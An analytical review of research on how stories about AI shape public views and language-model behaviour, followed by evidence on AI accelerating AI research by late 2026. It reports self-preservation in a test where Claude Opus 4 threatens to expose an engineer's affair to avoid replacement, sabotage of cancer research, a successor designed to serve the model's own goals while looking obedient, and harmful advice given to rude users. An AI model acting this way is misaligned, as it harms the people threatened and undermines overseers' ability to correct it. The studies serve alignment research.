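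In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 possible harms from AI. Both groups thought existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap in expected damage was especially wide for misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether voters are too alarmed, which a critic might blame on films, or experts are too complacent, since experts may have incentives to play down risks they are helping to create.

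### Science-fiction fans and killer robots

Another approach is to compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't. But people choose what they watch, so a difference between the groups may not be an effect of the films. Suppose that the films have no effect on anyone, that 300 of 1,000 people distrust machines by temperament, and that 60% of those 300 are heavy viewers, compared with 30% of everyone else. A survey would then find distrust among 180 of the 390 heavy viewers (46%) and 120 of the 610 light viewers (20%).

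The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to overcome this problem in a 2018 paper, "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?", which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person deciding to kill. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that on-screen robots would be fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

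Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong, but give no figure for it in their summary. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the label made no difference, and concluded that people feared killer robots because the weapons themselves were frightening.

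The effect of the reminder is more informative than the fans' greater opposition, because fans did not choose the order of the questions. It suggests that stories people remember can affect their opinions when something brings those stories to mind. But the most devoted fans were a small part of the sample, and results from small subgroups often fail to replicate. People who have just listed a dozen robot films may also guess what the researchers are looking for.

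When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Respondents mostly gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. The political scientist Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter's earlier work in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). In his experiments, support for autonomous weapons rose when the question made them seem more necessary. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) adds that many American experiments describe terrorist targets, which may make people more willing to approve. Such changes would be surprising if people's views came mainly from a fixed fear learned from films.

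### What warnings do to other worries

Many people who study AI think talk of extinction distracts the public. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that popular culture had polarised views of AI and that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing problems. One interviewee said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" that made the subject easy to discuss, but that this did not make it the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

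Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group does.

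The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. They rose by 0.12 in the third, but that increase could easily have been due to chance.

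One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and three or four of those tests would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore applied a stricter standard, which the drop narrowly missed, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a cut-off of 0.05.

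The third experiment, with 4,800 people, was partly a check on the earlier results. This time the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. That is good evidence that the drop was a fluke, at least among Americans. But the third experiment included no Britons, so it did not repeat the British half of the second experiment.

When announcing the work, Hoes said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but argues that its use makes the result more credible, because Hoes did not seem to want to defend people who warn about extinction. It also argues that worries about AI usually go together. A person who learns that companies do not fully understand their systems has reason to worry about both biased decisions and loss of control.

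A more basic limitation of the experiments is that ratings don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can give every danger ten out of ten, even though an hour spent campaigning against one can't be spent on another. A stricter test would give each person £100 to divide among charities that work on different AI risks, and see whether the extinction headlines moved money away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which is closer to such a test, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Governments and funders, which have fixed budgets, might behave differently from people filling in a questionnaire.

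It is also unclear how literally participants took the scales. They rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, whereas the voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought existential risks were much more damaging. Many people may have understood "existential risk" to mean another serious social problem.

Hoes and Gilardi used real headlines rather than fiction, and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. This made the comparison cleaner, but it left out the characters and plots that Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought caused the harm.

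Field's survey of experts came closer to testing the effect of a story. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again. One text, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The others were computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about controlling AI, engineer Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or extinction.

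Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Lifland had expected a story to make the danger feel more real, but these experts gave no sign that it did. However, only 87 people, about 22 per reading, went on from the readings to the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

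### The effect of one more story

The participants in all these experiments had already lived with stories about AI for years, and even people in the control group had probably heard of killer robots. The experiments therefore measure how one more warning affects someone who already knows many such stories. Finding no effect could mean that these stories don't change people's views, or that earlier stories had already changed them.

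Comparing countries with different stories might help show whether fiction affects people's views. Cave and colleagues mention that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than people in Britain about having an AI as a friend. But these countries also differ in religion, work, family life and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fiction. A better study would follow children for years and record what they watched and what they had believed beforehand.

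Even without fiction, many people might see AI as an agent with plans of its own, because people see motives and feelings in much simpler things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI as human-like, but their review also describes other causes. In a classic experiment, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy that it did not have.

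The distraction claim has failed its best test so far, but that test measured only the immediate effect of a few headlines. The claim about lifelong influence remains open. Critics who believe it need their own evidence, because weak experiments against it don't make it true.

### Whether stories narrow people's thinking

People might keep worrying about present harms but think of only a few of them, because familiar plots repeat the same dangers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question with 45 participants in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. Each participant filled in a form describing a health product that uses AI and how it might help or harm people. One group did this straight away. Another first read short stories, written with a language model, in which such a product helped or harmed someone. A third discussed the stories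 with simulated experts before filling in the form.

Two people then sorted the harms participants named into 17 types. Among those who had read no stories, three types made up 79% of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The answers from the groups that had read stories were spread more widely across the types. Cultural harms, political and civic harms, and violence that technology makes easier appeared only in the group that had discussed the stories.

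Zhao and colleagues measured this spread with Shannon entropy, which depends on the share *p* of the answers that falls into each type:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is 0 if everyone names the same harm, 2 if the answers divide evenly among four types of harm, and about 4.1 if they divide evenly among all 17. It was 2.33 for people who had read no stories, 2.93 for those who had only read them and 3.70 for those who had also discussed them. These scores correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm. The stories also widened the range of benefits that people named.

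Comparing the first two groups is a better way to judge what stories do by themselves, because the third group also had a conversation, with extra time to think and simulated experts to prompt them. A discussion without any story might have helped just as much. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most participants had technical backgrounds, so patients or doctors might respond differently, and Zhao and colleagues measured only the short-term effect.

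Participants may also have repeated ideas from the stories. In one of the sample simulations behind the stories, a stress monitor flags a patient for "possible emotional masking", with a note about Southeast Asian styles of expression. Participants later praised the stories for raising "masking of feelings" and "the lack of cultural context". A plain list of 17 harms might have broadened their answers with even less effort.

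Stories could help people name more harms while distorting their sense of how likely those harms are. Yudkowsky complained that a vivid story makes one outcome seem too likely, and Zhao and colleagues did not ask how likely the harms were.

Still, the results count against the idea that stories about AI narrow people's thinking simply because they are stories. The people who read none gave the narrowest range of answers. Repeating a single plot might well narrow that range further, but these participants read about particular products that helped or harmed particular patients, which is very different from watching another story about a robot uprising. This kind of fiction could even serve Farrell and Shalizi's purposes. An agency planning to summarise public comments with AI could first ask its staff to read a story about the shopkeeper on the island, and see whether they thought of other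 people whose letters the software might lose.

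## What stories about AI do to language models

The effects of stories about AI are easier to study in language models than in people, who have heard such stories all their lives. Researchers can train a new model from scratch and choose what it learns about AI, or give an existing model a few thousand extra stories and see what changes. Experiments of both kinds in 2026 showed that writing about AI can change how a model behaves. Nobody has yet separated the effect of fiction from that of news, research papers and other writing about AI.

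### How a story could affect a model

Suppose a model fresh from pretraining has to continue a text about an AI assistant whose company plans to switch it off. To predict what the assistant does next, the model uses patterns in its training data about AIs in that position, many of which come from people imagining machines that fight back. Developers can't cover every situation in post-training, and in the situations they miss, the model may rely on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

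OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes self-fulfilling misalignment as the idea that agents learning from depictions of misaligned AI come to behave that way themselves. Those depictions include safety research as well as novels. A paper warning that an AI might deceive its developers also describes that deception, so people who write warnings could, in principle, help to bring about what they fear.

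Language models learn from a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an analysis of the roughly 170,000 books that Meta used to train its LLaMA model, about a third of which were fiction. Books are only part of the training data, though, and most novels have no AI in them. Roland and So also compared two versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They concluded that fiction mainly helped the model produce plausible people who don't exist.

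A chatbot's assistant is roughly this sort of character. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah call their version of the idea the persona selection model. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them.

### Four models with different training text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It compares models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. A third got ordinary text plus documents in which AIs face a high-stakes decision and do the wrong thing, and a fourth got ordinary text plus documents in which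 they do the right thing. The extra documents made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote them as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science-fiction passages and film plots.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on published work on AI safety. One draws on *AI 2027*, in which an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor and wants it to be loyal to Agent-4. The question puts the model in the same position and lets it choose between building a successor that really accepts the developers' goals and building one that serves the model's own goals while looking obedient.

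The extra documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether a model had learned anything more general. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after all the models went through the same post-training.

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
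|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned examples only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The good examples had by far the clearest effect, cutting misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. They worked just as well on situations the documents had not covered, and most of the benefit remained after post-training.

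The bad examples had a much less clear effect. Adding them throughout training raised misaligned answers only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on them gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they say that several of their results lack a clear explanation.

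A model answering at random would give misaligned answers half the time. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, so a rise to 51% may be weak evidence of what the model had learned to expect of AIs, although an average near 50% can also hide strong leanings in both directions. The 74% is well above chance, and it is Tice and colleagues' best evidence that descriptions of bad AIs can make a model worse. They got it by saving the misaligned documents for a last, short stage of training, and the effect outlasted post-training. But science fiction is normally mixed in with the rest of a model's training data, which is more like the condition where the effect was small.

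### What the filter removed

The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering shows that something in ordinary writing about AI was making the model's answers worse, but not that science fiction was responsible, because the filter removed far more than stories. It removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, and also any that mentioned OpenAI, "large language models" or a leading AI safety organisation. A second rule removed documents in which a word like "robot" appeared along with a word like "dangerous". One of the documents removed was a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

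Altogether the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Tice and colleagues wanted to catch nearly everything relevant, which made sense because they were asking whether discussion of AI matters at all. Measuring how much of the effect comes from fiction would require removing the novels, film summaries and fan fiction while leaving the safety papers and the news, then doing the reverse. Each model in the study cost about $35,000 to train, so an AI company could easily afford the experiment.

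The team also tried adding fiction by itself to make models better. They wrote a kindly AI into old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a loyal artificial companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Most of the text in a long story is scenery and plot, and a model this small may not be able to generalize from a loyal companion on a raft to a decision about deceiving its developers. The other documents also had an advantage because they closely resembled the test questions.

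Tice and colleagues' results also warrant caution more generally because they trained each mixture only once, and their models were too weak to use tools or carry out a plan. A multiple-choice answer shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a stronger model does when it has access to someone's email. Good examples also did not reliably protect the models against later damage. After further training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four models became misaligned on unrelated subjects, including the one that had started with the best score.

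### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Opus 4, in a role at a fictional company. According to Fortune (2025), the model read in the company's email that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly in such tests.

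A year later Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The press covered this explanation eagerly, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) was a typical headline.

The technical account is more careful than the headlines, which reported only the internet's influence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. The model might have picked up bad habits from training in other skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third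 is mostly right, because the great majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. On this account, Anthropic's own training left a gap, and what the model had learned from the internet filled it.

Some of the evidence comes from a related test in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it called the AI Claude. Post-training had apparently tied the model's good behaviour partly to the Claude character, so a different name made that behaviour less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go.

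This supports the idea that the model was falling back on something, but doesn't show that it was science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AIs from such stories, but they report no experiment that removed them. They found instead that adding good stories improved behaviour. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a remedy can work whatever caused the problem. A driving course, for example, can make a reckless driver safer whether the recklessness came from action films or from being late for work.

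The blackmail has other plausible causes. Pretraining text also contains many human blackmailers, real and invented. The reasoning models wrote in these tests often didn't depend on playing a villain. One model, whose instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, reasoned that it could not serve them after being shut down, noted that blackmail was an ethical grey area, and decided to use the affair. This is the old argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. A model could have learned it from safety papers or worked it out from the situation. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model did something, and here it fits at least three explanations equally well.

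### What good stories changed

Anthropic's researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training a model on thousands of examples of an assistant turning down temptations like those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also thought about its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then had a model write stories about AIs that behaved in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many in a later batch described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories from this later batch to other training documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Their best combination of stories and documents about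 the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

That is a large improvement, but blackmail still occurs in about one test in five. Stories weren't essential. Training on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice brought the average rate of misbehaviour down to about 1%. Adding tools to the safety training also helped, even when they were no use for the task. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes a story effective, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

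Tice and colleagues had less success with stories about kind AIs, but their result is hard to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic used much more capable models, and its stories explained the reasons for a character's choices. The story about Huckleberry Finn's companion probably gave fewer of the companion's reasons.

### Human characters matter too

Models also pick up behavior from human characters, so a company could not solve the whole problem by finding stories about evil AIs and outnumbering them. Cocola, McKinney and colleagues (*Story Imprinting*, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with no AI in them. In 100 of these, a helpful person gives good advice until someone insults them, and then gives advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. In the other 5,900, nobody is insulted and the advice stays good.

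Afterwards the researchers tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as cooking, money and home safety. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but gave it 16% of the time when the user became rude, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. In one case from this line of experiments, a model gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then, after the user insulted it, recommended bypassing the breaker.

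Models even picked up attitudes that no character stated. In another set of stories, characters gave correct advice about spreadsheets while the narration described their body language. A model trained on stories in which the characters seemed comfortable at the keyboard chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time, compared with 16% for a model trained on stories in which they stiffened at the mention of a formula.

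Cocola and colleagues also tested which characters influence a model most. They wrote stories in which helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks when told not to do something. For example, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. After training on these stories, the assistant produced the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed the assistant to be dismissive, the preference reversed. They call this the affinity effect, in which a model playing a character is influenced most by similar characters.

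In a preliminary experiment, stories about AIs had no significantly greater influence than stories about people. So a character's resemblance to the model in manner may matter more than whether it is a machine. If the same holds in ordinary training, which nobody has tested, HAL should be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is courteous, knowledgeable and eager to help for much of the film. A treacherous human butler might be just as bad. Cocola and colleagues mention an earlier study by Roger Grosse and others that is consistent with this. It estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down, and one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

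These stories were short, artificial and concentrated, whereas a real model's training data mixes fiction with an enormous amount of other text. When the researchers mixed their stories with something more like normal pretraining data, the effect on an untuned model was substantially weaker. The results are also somewhat hard to explain with the persona selection model. No familiar character talks about bees when told not to do something, so post-training can't simply have selected a character who already did it.

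### How long the effect lasts

Companies train their models much more than most of these experiments did, and what a model learns from stories affects its final behaviour only if it lasts through that training. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) review the evidence that models inherit narrative habits from human writing. They raise this additional training as an objection to their own thesis, because repeatedly retraining a model on human judgements of its answers makes it hard to trace any particular behaviour back to storytelling in the original text.

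Experiments have produced different results on how much of the effect survives later training. In the work of Tice and colleagues, the effects of good examples lasted through post-training, but this did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets rewards for success. At Anthropic, the benefits of documents about the constitution did last through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. According to a summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), when OpenAI followed up the work of Tice and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear as models learned to reason at length.

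Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training conflicts with what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares the work out fairly. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. On new cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk ignored the charter and took the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

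In conversation, the two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable. Both could explain the charter and said they preferred following rules to making money. This was one artificial task, and the researchers ran most versions of it only once, but it suggests that a fairly small amount of later training can override a large amount of earlier training text, whether that text is good or bad. A company that relies on uplifting stories could end up with a model that talks like their hero but does whatever its later training rewarded.

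### Imitation and real conduct

Much of this fits Farrell and Shalizi's view. Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors argued in *Science* that a model is a compressed version of human culture. If so, changing the culture it is trained on should change its output, and it does. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail is also close to Shalizi's view of models that play at being agents, because a model that was continuing a thriller could have produced the blackmail without wanting to survive.

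A less dramatic result from Cocola and colleagues is also relevant to the social-technology framing. They wrote stories in which people argued about whether to put future generations or people alive today first, and gave some characters a Yale sweatshirt and others a cup from Wichita State. The model trained on these stories favoured future generations in 55% of its answers when the characters from elite universities had defended them, and in 21% when those characters had taken the other side, though nobody had told it that Yale mattered more. An agency that used such a model to summarise letters from the public would have reason to check whether it gave more weight to letters from people who seemed to have higher status.

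In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories of AIs that want to survive and manipulate people "say more about us" than about language models. Her first example is one the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In Harari's version, GPT-4 could not solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person online to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls this "wildly misleading" and turns to the transcripts of the experiment.

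Her complaint also applies to the blackmail test. People at Anthropic invented the affair, the looming replacement and the incriminating emails, and a model trained on human writing continued the story in a familiar way. The result is poor evidence that Claude has a will to live. It also doesn't show how often a deployed model would blackmail someone in an office where nobody had set up the situation.

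Gefter's point is about what goes on inside the model, but for the person who receives a threatening email, the threat is the same whether the sender wanted to survive or was imitating a character who did. Real offices also contain affairs, grudges and plans to replace software, so a model with access to real email could come across the beginning of a thriller that nobody meant to write, and continue it by sending a real message.

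A critic who traces an engineer's fear of scheming machines to old novels assumes that the novels affected the engineer but not the machines. Once the novels are in a language model's training data, they may affect both. The novels that caused the engineer's fear could then also help make it correct, so tracing the fear to them would no longer count against it.

The argument applies to only some dangers. A model can imitate deceit, sabotage or blackmail because it already has the skills they require, such as writing a plausible email. But it can't become a superintelligence by imitating one, just as an actor can't learn surgery by playing a surgeon. These experiments therefore make loss of control through bad behaviour somewhat more credible, but they are not evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

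The results from Tice and colleagues give writers little reason to stop imagining bad machines. Removing discussion of AI from the training data improved the models far less than adding good examples did, and after post-training the filtered model was only four points better than the ordinary one on the matched questions. Many of the good examples also included a bad option, such as deceiving someone or seizing more power, which the AI considered and rejected.

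## What AI systems had done by late 2026

Farrell and Shalizi say they are neither predicting nor testing, so nobody can score their essay as a set of forecasts. But each framing gives reasons to expect some things more than others. If the singularity framing is right, AI should speed up AI research, and each speed-up should lead to more. If AI is a normal technology, people and organisations should hold back much of what it makes possible. Farrell and Shalizi also write, in passing, that language models handle novelty badly and become less coherent the longer they reason. By December 2026 there was evidence on all of these points, although some of the most important evidence is not public.

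### Anthropic's pace of improvement

Good's intelligence explosion begins with machines that help design better machines. The best evidence on whether this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

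According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes METR as saying more simply that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

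The figure depends on how it is calculated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

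METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check that guess and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to take out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is plausible. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and a finding by outsiders that its products were improving at double speed could help the sale. METR took no payment for the work.

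Even the change of pace is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist has proposed a good rival explanation in a long-running comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He or she points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI doing research, since the models of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show no such speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of the same training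 method a year later.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its claim about AI concerns why progress has stayed fast since then. If Anthropic has caught up on a training method, its scores in 2027 should keep rising along a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should bend upwards.

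### Whether the loop sustains itself

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year, 4 from more computing power and 6 from better methods. If computing power still adds 4 points, a gain of 20 requires 16 from better methods, or 2.7 times as many as before. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If labour and computing matter equally, and the supply of computing doesn't speed up, then research output grows only with the square root of labour:

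labour needed = 2.7² ≈ 7 times as much

Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because a faster team uses up the easy ideas sooner and has to work harder for each new one. She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

That estimate is very uncertain. In METR's *Notes*, a page of its less polished research, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he infers only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

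An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one bigger, even if the company gets no more computers. If AI's help adds 10 points of progress in the first round and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total approaches 50 points but never passes it. If each later round adds 120% as much, the gains go 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Both processes look impressive at first, and an observer in the first or second round would have trouble telling them apart.

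In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings strongly persuaded him that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling without a shortage of computing for experiments rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would stop the process, though it could still slow the process later. METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

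Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed an early warning threshold.

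### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's chief scientist published a second kind of evidence on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and is low when the model gives high probability to each word that comes next. Because pretraining teaches next-word prediction, this measure is likely to stay useful for longer than an exam on which models eventually score 100%.

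Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

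There is again a more ordinary explanation for this steep rise. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. If so, the steep rise will end. gw doesn't claim to know this, but reasonably treats it as the default explanation unless another fits the evidence better.

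Other measurements of OpenAI's models also don't show the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about this mismatch between the loss and two broader indexes of capability. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The omission is large, since Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports roughly the same loss for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

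That comparison is also awkward for the social-technology framing, which treats language models as compressed human writing. If two models compress text about equally well but one is far more capable, what developers do after the compression deserves more than a brief mention.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates forward

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November in response to METR, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. It put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the same team's 2025 scenario.

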